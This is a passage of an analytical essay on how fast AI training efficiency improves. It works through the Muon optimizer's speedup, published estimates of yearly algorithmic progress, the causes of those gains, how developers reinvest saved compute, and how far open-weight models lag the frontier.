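Even a small positive slope would matter, since δ = 0.02 would raise the speedup to 1.65 at 10^27 FLOP. But the existing comparisons probably cover too narrow a range to distinguish such a slope from zero. Until someone measures Muon's slope over a wider range, a constant gain is the most reasonable assumption.

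### The running example combined with other gains

Muon's speedup of 1.25 comes from tests on modern Transformers, so it should already account for most of the overlap with their other components. It may not account for overlap with new data, lower precision or other changes a developer makes at the same time. The safest method is to train models using the complete new recipe with Muon and with AdamW, tuning both optimizers. The difference shows what Muon adds to that recipe, without the need to multiply separate speedups.

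Without such a test, the running example needs a discount. In the comparison of the LSTM with the modern Transformer, the joint gain was about two thirds of the predicted gain on a logarithmic scale. The figures of Patel and Han give a similar share. If we assume that Muon also keeps two thirds of its logarithmic gain, its pretraining speedup in GPU-hours falls from 1.22 to

1.22^(2/3) = 1.14

If pretraining takes 60% of training compute, the speedup for training as a whole is 1 / (0.4 + 0.6 / 1.14) = 1.08, down from 1.12. Training a model then takes about 93% of the GPU-hours it would take with AdamW. At the current growth rate of 5 times a year, frontier training compute grows by a factor of 1.08 in about two and a half weeks.

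## Estimating how fast training efficiency improves each year

Muon's 1.08-times gain for training as a whole is a small part of the yearly growth in training efficiency. Researchers estimate this growth from records of past models. They either pick a capability and track the least compute that any model has needed to reach it, or they fit a statistical model that relates capability, compute and time. The estimates range from less than 2 times to 60 times a year, partly because the data are poor and partly because the studies measure different things.

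### The least compute for a fixed capability

Two models are enough for a simple estimate. If one model reached a capability with compute C_old, and another reached the same capability t years later with C_new, then

yearly gain = (C_old / C_new)^(1/t)

Suppose one model scores 40 on a test after training with 10^25 FLOP, and another reaches the same score 18 months later with 5 × 10^23. The later model needed 20 times less compute, so efficiency grew by a factor of 20^(1/1.5), or about 7.4, per year. With more models, researchers plot each new record for the least compute needed to reach the score against its date and fit a line.

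Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimated this rate for image recognition. They found that by 2019 a model could match the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, with 44 times less compute, which means efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year. An inefficiently trained starting model makes later progress look faster, just as a badly tuned baseline makes a new optimizer look better. If AlexNet's developers had stopped after 62 passes through the training images, the total gain would have been a factor of 30 instead of 44.

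Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, applied the method to language models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of several benchmarks. For each of a series of score levels, he fitted a line to the training compute needed to reach it over time. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and the weighted mean, with weights Scher chose by judgement, fell about 60-fold. After considering other studies, he expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

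The mean is so much higher than the median because a few lines are very steep, and a single compute-heavy model can produce such a line. If the first developer in the assumed example had wasted most of its compute and used 10^26 FLOP, the estimate would rise from 7.4 to 34 times a year, even though the later model is the same.

Something similar happened with xAI's Grok 3. It was the first model in Scher's data to pass a score of 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it about a week later with far less estimated compute. Training methods did not improve that much in a week, but the trend line for this score implies a 30,000-fold efficiency gain per year. In a more extreme case from Epoch AI's newsletter, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Over a full year, that pace would produce a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times.

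However, Grok 3 only partly explains Scher's high result. When he left out both Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, another compute-heavy model, the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44 while the median stayed at 16, so the median is the safer estimate.

Excluding high-compute models also doesn't correct errors in the estimates for low-compute models. The method uses the lowest compute at each date, so it tends to select models whose compute has been underestimated. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates as high as 200× per year because of a few wrong entries.

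### Fitting capability, compute and time together

A statistical model can use every model on record instead of only the cheapest ones. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted one to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. This is the study behind the 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues tried to rebuild. It starts from a scaling law for N parameters and D tokens:

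L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Ho and his co-authors replaced N and D with effective amounts that grow over time:

N_eff = N · e^(p·t) and D_eff = D · e^(q·t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and the fit estimates p and q. Compute is proportional to N · D, so effective compute grows at the rate p + q. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

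The team tried about 90 versions of the model and chose one that was good at predicting results left out of the fit. In this version, better methods doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold increase per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3, and most people who cite it round it to 3. A later calculation with updated data, reported in Epoch AI's newsletter, widened the interval for the yearly increase to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) had used a similar method and found a doubling time of 9 months for image classifiers.

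Both studies assume steady exponential growth. The language study's main model also assumes the same growth rate for runs of every size. Ho and colleagues tested versions in which the scaling exponents could vary, which predicted the left-out results almost as well. The historical data therefore can't show whether new methods shifted the scaling curve or made it steeper. If they made it steeper, as the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer apparently did, part of the measured yearly rate comes from larger runs rather than new ideas.

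Compute and methods also improved at the same time, so a regression has trouble telling their effects apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by comparing models that share a training recipe. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k · ln C + b

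The number k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three families of Meta's Llama models. The average was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, so

yearly gain = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result is very sensitive to k, which is based on only 12 models. The original Llama family gives a gain of 5× a year, Llama 2 gives 4×, and Llama 3.1 gives 20×. In the Llama 3.1 family, k is only 0.12, so compute accounts for less of the historical improvement and better methods must account for more. Ho and his co-authors could not explain why this family differs. Across the three families, the 95% intervals range from 1× to 50× a year.

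Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a different measure of capability, METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. They assumed that

time horizon ∝ (efficiency × compute)^γ

Whitfill and his co-authors estimated γ at 0.454 from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A time horizon that doubles every 7 months grows 3.3 times a year, which requires effective compute to grow by 3.3^(1/0.454), or about 14 times. If training compute grows 4 times a year, the remaining factor of about 3.5 comes from efficiency. They also arrived at 3.5 using compute estimates for the models METR tested, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 37.

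Time horizons measure something closer to useful work than loss on Wikipedia text does, and they include gains from post-training. But the estimate depends on two model families, and one of them, Llama 3.1, made the Rosetta Stone estimate jump to 20.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used the largest dataset, which covers 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 with scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro. They regressed each score on the model's compute, release period and developer, and found that ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. They used that rate to convert the improvement between periods into compute. Progress shared across developers between early 2023 and late 2024 was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6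 years apart, so this is a factor of roughly 3.5 per year.

### The estimates side by side

In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed most of this evidence in Epoch AI's newsletter and called it shoddy. His best guess was that training efficiency grows 10-fold a year, counting all training compute including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. One reason he gave to doubt this estimate is that it would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although the two are not that different as algorithms.

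The newest estimate is lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four earlier results to get 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli gave half the weight to a study of prices for running open models, because he was more interested in the efficiency of running AI systems than of training them. The other half went to three training estimates. One of these, at 1.09 times a year, counts only the gains in the study by Gundlach and colleagues that don't depend on scale. Using that study's total gain instead would have raised the pooled rate to about 2.8.

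| Source and date | Data | Method | Gain per year (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Least compute for AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7 (none given) |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Image classifiers | Statistical model | 2.5 (95%: 1.4–10) |
| Ho and colleagues, March 2024 | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Statistical model, pretraining only | 2.7 (95%: 1.8–6.3, later 1.5–64) |
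| Whitfill and colleagues, November 2025 | METR time horizons | Statistical model | 3.5 (95%: 1.9–37) |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | Statistical model | 6 (95%, across families: 1–50) |
| MIRI, December 2025 | Language models, 2023–2025 | Least compute for each score | Median 16, weighted mean 60; overall guess 20 (80%: 2–200) |
| Mertens and colleagues, February 2026 | 809 language models, 2022–2025 | Regression with developer effects | About 3.5, converted from 7.5 in total |
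| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, February 2026 | Earlier studies | Judgement | 10 (80%: 2–50) |
| Tadepalli, October 2026 | Four earlier estimates | Weighted average | 2.5 (range: 1.5–7.5) |

These estimates are not independent. Several use the same Epoch AI compute figures, Anson Ho worked on two of the statistical studies and wrote the review, and Tadepalli's pool includes two of the other estimates in the table.

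Publications that rely on these estimates use very different ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a rate of 2 to 6 times a year. The forecast *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses 3 in its calculations but mentions a newer estimate of 6. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about governments' ability to restrain AI, quotes a range of 3 to 60. It helps to check which rate each one uses before comparing their conclusions.

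### Unequal laboratories, targeted benchmarks and hidden compute

One company's model can be far more efficient than another's from the same month, but most of the statistical studies assume that everyone's methods are equally good at a given date. If the mix of companies in the data changes over time, the estimated rate of progress comes out too high or too low. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make growth as much as nine times slower than Ho's work had found. If "nine times slower" refers to the logarithmic growth rate, growth of 3 times a year would become 1.13 times a year.

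The differences between companies are large. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, and Microsoft 60 times as much. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. Their regression allows for each major developer's average quality and still finds a gain of about 3.5 times a year, which is evidence against the most extreme version of Whitfill's objection. It does not fully answer the objection, because the regression treats each company's advantage as constant and so can't account for a company whose methods improve faster than everyone else's.

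Another problem is that developers can choose training data that resemble a popular benchmark, which makes scores, and therefore measured efficiency, rise faster than general ability. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with a set of difficult mathematics problems, their estimate of shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, or from about 3.5 to 4.4 times a year. They suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics.

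Anson Ho thinks this calls for only slightly more skepticism, because models carry over some of what they learn to new tasks. The 2024 study offers a partial check, since it used the loss on ordinary text instead of exam scores. It found that efficiency improved 2.7-fold a year, but for an earlier period and for pretraining only. Its lower rate could mean that benchmarks exaggerate progress, or that post-training has added to it.

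Post-training compute is harder to account for because companies rarely publish it. If a developer starts using as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, but the database lists only the pretraining compute, the model appears twice as efficient as it is. This error raises the measured rate of improvement only while post-training compute is growing relative to pretraining compute.

For models before 2025, the error is probably small. Scher believed that post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pretraining for the vast majority of the models in his data. The error may be larger for newer models. According to Epoch AI's research overview, *AI software progress*, OpenAI scaled up post-training for GPT-5, which is a smaller model than GPT-4.5.

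Leaving out post-training altogether is the opposite error, because post-training methods have also improved. The newsletter estimates a roughly 10-fold gain on some science and mathematics tests from early reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Part of that gain comes from using much more compute for each answer. Anthropic has informally estimated a threefold gain per year from post-training improvements, but without supporting calculations.

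### Better data or better algorithms

The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of the yearly gain, which many people call "algorithmic progress", comes from better data rather than a steady supply of inventions like Muon. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but they now process their text heavily, aim it at the skills they want and generate much of it with other models. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, his evidence includes the revenue of Surge AI, a training data supplier, which was over $1 billion. Anson Ho adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data.

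Part of this gain arises because most databases leave out the compute of the larger model that generated a small model's training text. Millidge's examples include the Phi models, which Microsoft trained largely on synthetic text. They may be one reason Microsoft appears 60 times as efficient as small developers.

Synthetic data and distillation can't easily account for the whole gain, though. The Rosetta Stone study excluded models known to be distilled and still found a gain of 6 times a year. Outsiders often can't tell which models are distilled, so some probably remained in the data. The best experimental evidence comes from Patel and Han, who found that over six years, newer data gave a 12-fold gain, or 1.5 times a year, and newer model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain, or 1.2 times a year. Data therefore contributed more, as Millidge says. Multiplying the two gains would give about 1.9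 times a year, but using newer data and recipes together gave only about a 15-fold gain, or 1.6 times a year. The true total is likely to be higher, because their models were small and they tested neither synthetic data nor post-training.

Steven Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion by listing the individual algorithms. In the February 2026 revision of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he excludes the Transformer itself and the corrected rule for balancing parameters and data. For everything else since 2018, he counts a factor of 2 or 3 for mixture-of-experts layers, less than 1.5 for five smaller changes combined, and another 2 for methods that Gundlach and colleagues left out. The product is less than 10, or about 30% a year.

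Like Gundlach and colleagues, Byrnes thinks the 8-month halving time in the 2024 study is mostly a side effect of scale. He also disputes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that efficiency was improving by a factor of about 4 each year. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of about 16,000 over seven years.

Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some improvements twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their peak speed. It buys more chips, the extra communication lowers this to 40%, and its engineers then bring it back to 60%. Someone could call this a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but a forecaster who had already assumed the new chips would run at 60% would be counting that gain twice. Savings of this kind are also limited, since no chip can exceed its peak speed.

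Byrnes's argument limits how much algorithms contributed, but doesn't limit the total improvement. He accepts that better data, longer context windows and new kinds of post-training were important, but counts them separately. Some of his factors are guesses, and he says he has no experience training language models, while Amodei knows methods that Anthropic has never published. Amodei may also have meant only the recent rate. Still, nobody has published a list of algorithms that accounts for a gain of close to 4 times a year without relying on scale.

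The source of the efficiency gains affects how far ahead a forecaster can extend the trend. If larger runs produced much of the gain, efficiency will improve more slowly when compute growth slows. If the gain came from data generated by stronger models, it helps followers more than the leader.

### Catch-up and the frontier

The rate of catch-up is how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls. The frontier rate is how fast better methods increase the effective compute of the most advanced models. Catch-up is easier to measure because measuring it requires only models' scores, dates and compute. To measure the frontier rate directly, a developer would have to repeat one of today's largest training runs with methods from several years ago. Nobody funds such an experiment, so researchers extrapolate from scaling curves.

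Catch-up is probably faster than progress at the frontier. A follower can distill the leader's model, copy published methods and aim for a target it knows is possible. It can also run many more experiments, because smaller models cost less. Scale-dependent gains favor the leader, since they are largest in the largest runs, but they don't seem to outweigh the follower's advantages.

Results from Mertens and colleagues show how much the definition matters. General improvements in methods raised efficiency 7.5-fold over the whole period. But the least compute a major developer used to reach a low MMLU-Pro score (15% after adjusting for guessing) fell 50-fold. Including small developers, it fell about 8,000-fold. These declines took at most 26 months, so the annual rates were at least 6-fold and 60-fold, respectively. Scher's median of 16 and mean of 60 lie in the same range, so they are plausible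 as rates of catch-up.

Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute 77% of the best model's performance at the start of the period and 88% at the end. The exact shares are doubtful because they estimate that compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the two models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, which seems too high. By the 6ND rule, Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train on its 2 trillion tokens, so GPT-4.5 would have needed about eight times the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. If compute grew less, better methods would account for more of the improvement.

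The estimates therefore answer different questions:

| What a forecaster wants to know | Closest estimates | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| How fast existing capabilities get cheaper to reach | MIRI; Hernandez and Brown for older image models | 16 to 60; 1.7 |
| How fast methods improve across all developers | Ho and colleagues (2024); Mertens and colleagues | 2.7; about 3.5 |
| How much methods add at the frontier | Whitfill and colleagues; the Rosetta Stone study | 3.5; 6 |
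| How fast a fixed task gets cheaper to run | Tadepalli | 2.5 |

Even the estimates for frontier models are indirect, because they assume that more compute improves the leading closed models as much as it improved the one or two families of open models that were measured.

A frontier rate of about 2 to 10 times a year is defensible, with 3 or 4 as the best single value. Rates below 2 come mainly from experiments that leave out post-training and synthetic data. A rate of 10 is possible if recent post-training has added as much as Anson Ho thinks, but estimates for the frontier are lower. For catch-up, the defensible range is 5 to 60 times a year, and the median of 16 is a better starting point than the mean of 60. Both ranges are judgements, and the published intervals are wider.

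### The running example as part of the yearly rate

An optimizer gain of 1.1 to 2 times can't explain a trend like this, because it comes only once, while the yearly gain has to come again every year. A one-time gain g is worth 12 · ln g / ln r months of progress if efficiency improves r times a year:

| Muon's gain | At 2 times a year | At 3 times a year | At 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08 (all of training, after overlap) | 1.3 months | 0.8 months | 0.4 months |
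| 1.25 (pretraining FLOPs, assumed for large models) | 3.9 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |
| 1.92 (as first reported) | 11.3 months | 7.1 months | 3.4 months |

If training efficiency triples each year, the corrected gain of 1.08 times equals less than four weeks of progress. Developers would need about 14 such non-overlapping gains every year to keep up that rate. Even if a new optimizer doubled efficiency every five years, a generous assumption, optimizers would raise efficiency by only 15% a year.

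Amodei's description of the work at AI companies, which Byrnes quotes, fits this arithmetic and makes Muon an ordinary improvement. Amodei says companies regularly find many improvements, most of which multiply training efficiency by around 1.2, some by around 2 and very few by around 10.

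## What developers do with the compute they save

With the corrected speedup of 1.08, a developer that switches to Muon needs about 7% fewer GPU-hours to train the same model. It can keep the money it saves or spend it on a better model or more experiments. How much Muon contributes to frontier progress depends on that choice.

### One budget, three uses

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on R&D compute. The final run for its next model costs $100 million, or 10% of the total, which is close to the share that Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI in 2024. The other $900 million pays for experiments, failed runs and models it never releases. Suppose also, for simplicity, that Muon speeds up only the final run.

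- **A cheaper model.** The planned model now costs $100 million / 1.08 = $92.6 million. The developer's chip use falls, and its models improve no faster than before.
- **A better model at the same price.** The run still costs $100 million and takes as many GPU-hours as before, but its effective compute is 8% higher. On Moonshot AI's curve for Muon, that lowers the loss by about 0.4%.
- **More experiments.** The developer trains the planned model and spends the remaining $7.4 million on tests. This pays for eight extra training runs, each a hundredth the size of the final one. Any benefit comes later, if the tests lead to better methods.

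| Use of the saving | Final run | Other R&D compute | Total | Next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model | $92.6M | $900M | $992.6M | As planned |
| Better model | $100M | $900M | $1,000M | Slightly better |
| More experiments | $92.6M | $907.4M | $1,000M | As planned |

The final run costs $92.6 million whether the developer opts for a cheaper model or more experiments, so an outsider can tell which it chose only from its total spending.

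Nobody could detect an 8% gain in a company's accounts, but the combined gain from all methods is much larger. If training efficiency triples in a year, a model planned at $100 million costs about $33 million, and it should be possible to see what happens to the other $67 million.

### DeepSeek and the fall in Nvidia's shares

On January 27, 2025, many investors bet that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. DeepSeek had released a free AI assistant the week before, and its stated training cost of less than $6 million had become widely known. *DeepSeek sparks global AI selloff, Nvidia losses about $593 billion of value* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, Reuters) reports that Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17% that day. The company lost $592.7 billion in market value, a one-day record for a Wall Street stock. Shares in electricity producers fell too, because investors had expected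 data centers to need much more power.

Brian Jacobsen, an economist at an investment firm, told the agency that DeepSeek's success could mean "less demand for chips" and less need for large data centers. Adrian Cox, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, expected the opposite, writing that "cheaper AI is likely to mean more AI". They were partly talking about different costs, because Cox meant the cost of using AI. That cost had also fallen, and DeepSeek claimed its reasoning model R1 was 20 to 50 times cheaper to use than OpenAI's o1.

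In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei argues that the savings from more efficient training are "entirely devoted to training smarter models", and that only a company's finances limit its spending. He writes that a method that doubles efficiency might let a developer solve 40% of a set of coding tasks for $5 million instead of $10 million, and 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. He says developers choose the larger run because a more capable model is worth so much more.

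He also argued that DeepSeek-V3's cost fit the existing trend. He guessed that the cost of a given capability was falling about 4-fold a year and that DeepSeek-V3 was about a factor of 2 in compute behind the best US models of the previous year, so a model 8 times cheaper than those would have been normal. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so DeepSeek's stated cost was on this trend at best. Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's shares baffling.

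Both factors in that calculation are guesses, and Amodei was not neutral. His company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek, and he wrote the essay to defend US restrictions on chip exports to China. But his claim about spending is specific enough to test.

Economists call the part of a saving that returns as extra use the rebound. If total use ends up higher than before, they speak of the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal and steam engines in 1865. Suppose a better method makes effective compute cheaper by a factor s, and a developer responds by buying s^ε times as much of it. Then

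new spending / old spending = s^(ε − 1)

The exponent ε is the price elasticity of demand. If efficiency doubles, spending falls by 29% when ε is 0.5 and rises by 41% when ε is 1.5. When ε is 1, spending stays the same and the whole saving goes into more effective compute. Investors who sold Nvidia because training had become cheaper were in effect betting that ε is below 1. Amodei's argument holds only if ε is at least 1, and his further claim that efficiency makes companies spend more requires ε to be above 1.

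### Spending after January 2025

Developers' spending on compute has risen. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its compute spending grows fourfold each year, and OpenAI's grows threefold. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

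The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has also grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This is weaker evidence about training, because Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

The training compute of the largest runs has kept growing about 5 times a year, but the largest models are not always the best ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than 3 times as much training compute as GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Growth of 5 times a year would have multiplied training compute by 56 over the same period. Many leading developers therefore did not put their savings into a much larger final run.

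### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more training compute for each new generation of GPT, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very likely used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year.

The reason was that reinforcement learning for reasoning models made post-training much more productive. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute 10-fold without losing performance. In its example, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance with $20 million and $2 million, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million.

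OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that the company lacked the time, experiments and post-training data to do so and was under pressure from competitors to release something. OpenAI may also have been reacting to GPT-4.5's performance. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models and saw this as a disaster.

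GPT-5 is a counterexample to the simplest version of Amodei's argument, in which developers put every saving into a stronger model for the same price. It also shows that a developer can run short of time or suitable data before it runs short of money. OpenAI's compute spending on research and development still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the case looks most like the third row of the table above, a cheaper final run and more experiments. That fits 2024, when most of OpenAI's compute went to experiments, according to Epoch AI.

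Epoch AI expected the exception to be temporary. Post-training compute can grow very fast while it is a small part of the total, but once it is as large as pretraining compute, tripling it greatly increases the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by September 2026, but it publishes so little about how it trains its models that outsiders can only estimate whether the prediction was right.

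### Other explanations for the growth

Companies spent more while training became more efficient, but several other things changed at the same time, so the efficiency gains didn't necessarily cause the extra spending.

Developers spend part of their compute budgets on serving users. According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on compute to serve users in 2025, compared with $4.1 billion for research and development. Demand for its models has grown quickly since, and the company has secured more compute to meet it.

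Revenue at the leading laboratories also grew, by a factor of 3 or 4 a year according to Epoch AI, about as fast as their compute spending. The laboratories also depend on outside capital. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) estimates that the infrastructure the largest ones are planning would cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their current profits. Investors may be paying for expected future capabilities, regardless of how efficient training becomes.

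A calculation shows how much this matters. Assume that efficiency grows 3 times a year and that chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar. Effective compute then becomes cheaper by a factor of 3 × 1.49, or about 4.5, each year. Anthropic's spending grows 4-fold, so it buys 4 × 4.5 = 18 times as much effective compute. If the falling price were the only cause,

ε = ln 18 / ln 4.5 = 1.9

This would be a strong Jevons paradox. But if revenue and new investment would have raised Anthropic's spending 4-fold even at constant prices, the falling price did not affect total spending, and ε is 1. If they would have raised it 6-fold, efficiency held spending down, and ε is about 0.7. The observed growth is the same in all three cases.

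A sudden, unexpected jump in efficiency would be a better test, because we could look for a change in spending right after it. If Amodei is right that DeepSeek-V3 was on trend, it wasn't such a jump, and no change should have followed. Chip sales haven't accelerated in any case. They have grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, which is slower than in 2023, though this could also be because manufacturers couldn't make chips any faster.

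Without a clean test, the best reason to believe that developers reinvest the compute they save is that compute is scarce. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the industry was not buying enough computing power to meet demand, even with record investment. A developer facing this shortage can use every GPU-hour that Muon frees, so it has little reason to leave chips idle or cancel orders. The record since 2025 therefore counts strongly against the fear that cheap training would soon shrink demand for chips. It supports Amodei's view that developers reinvest their savings, but gives little evidence of whether efficiency made them spend more than they otherwise would have.

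### Access for followers, performance for leaders

A saving that leaders put into stronger models also helps developers with less money. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects. The access effect is the fall in the investment that a given performance requires. The performance effect is the rise in performance that a given investment buys. Both follow from the same curve:

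p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the investment in dollars, f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance p. Better chips raise f_h, and better methods such as Muon raise f_a.

The access effect can be large. Pilz and colleagues cite a fall in the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image dataset, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Chips and methods together cut the cost 200-fold in four years, or about 3.8-fold a year.

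An example with assumed numbers illustrates their argument about leaders. A large developer spends $300 million on a run, a smaller company $10 million and an academic group $10,000. A new capability would take $600 million with today's methods. The large developer reaches it after efficiency doubles once. The smaller company needs a 60-fold gain, or about six doublings, and the academic group needs about 16 doublings. When the smaller company gets there, the large developer's run has 64 times the effective compute it started with, which is still 30 times the smaller company's.

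This result depends on everyone having the same methods and a constant budget. Pilz and colleagues discuss several ways in which reality differs:

- Leaders have increased their budgets faster than others, which widens the gap.
- Leading companies publish less than they used to and some design their own chips, so they may have efficiency gains that nobody else gets.
- In some tasks extra performance stops being useful. Programs recognized more than 99% of handwritten digits correctly by the early 2000s, so later followers could catch up completely.
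- A developer can release a model's weights, which lets others skip the cost of training it.

Muon is an exception to the trend towards secrecy because its inventors published it. It gives leading developers and their followers the same compute multiplier, so it doesn't help either group gain on the other.

The paper's model is conceptual and has no fitted slopes, so it can't predict how long a follower will take. Estimating that requires looking at actual releases.

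### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are models whose weights anyone can download. Between January and May 2026, the best of them were on average four months behind the best closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of benchmark results. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on December 3, 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

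Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, used METR's time horizons to estimate a lag of 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it is useful that its estimate roughly agrees with Epoch AI's. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in October 2026, and the British government's AI institute had earlier found four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The lag matters because leading developers tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, and it gives others time to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same abilities.

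General improvements in efficiency can't easily explain a lag as short as four months. If efficiency triples every year, four months of progress make up for a budget only 1.4 times smaller (3^(4/12)). If it rises tenfold every year, they make up for a budget 2.2 times smaller. The budget gap is probably much larger for many developers of open-weight models. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, although revenue is only a rough guide to training budgets.

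Distillation probably closes part of the gap. Once a leader offers a new model to customers, a follower can collect its answers and train on them. This can shorten the lag but can't put the follower ahead. In his essay, Amodei takes no position on reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models. Followers may also train for the public benchmarks that these comparisons use, in which case the real lag is longer.

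Open-weight models can still be expensive to run. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and running it takes at least eight of NVIDIA's most expensive GPUs. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model of any size scored three points below the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but the best one that fits on a single GPU scored 23 points below it.

The short lag also gives leading developers another reason to reinvest. Epoch AI argues that a company can hardly keep a market advantage without improving its models' capabilities when open models catch up so quickly. A developer that used Muon only to make last year's model more cheaply would soon be competing with free models of similar capability.

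### When a budget 30 times smaller reaches today's frontier

Without distillation or released weights, a follower has to wait until better methods make up for its smaller budget. If its budget is k times smaller than the leader's and efficiency grows r times a year, the wait is

t = ln k / ln r

A follower with a budget 30 times smaller would reach today's frontier in ln 30 / ln 3 = 3.1 years with gains of 3 times a year, or ln 30 / ln 10 = 1.5 years with gains of 10 times a year. Counting from December 2026, that means early 2030 or the middle of 2028.

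These dates assume that the follower always uses the same number of FLOPs. With a fixed budget in dollars, it also benefits from better chips, and it may be able to raise its budget:

| Follower's compute | Efficiency grows 3 times a year | Efficiency grows 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Constant FLOPs | 3.1 years (early 2030) | 1.5 years (mid-2028) |
| Constant dollars, chips improve 49% a year | 2.3 years (spring 2029) | 1.3 years (spring 2028) |
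| FLOPs grow 5 times a year, like the frontier's | 1.3 years (spring 2028) | 0.9 years (autumn 2027) |

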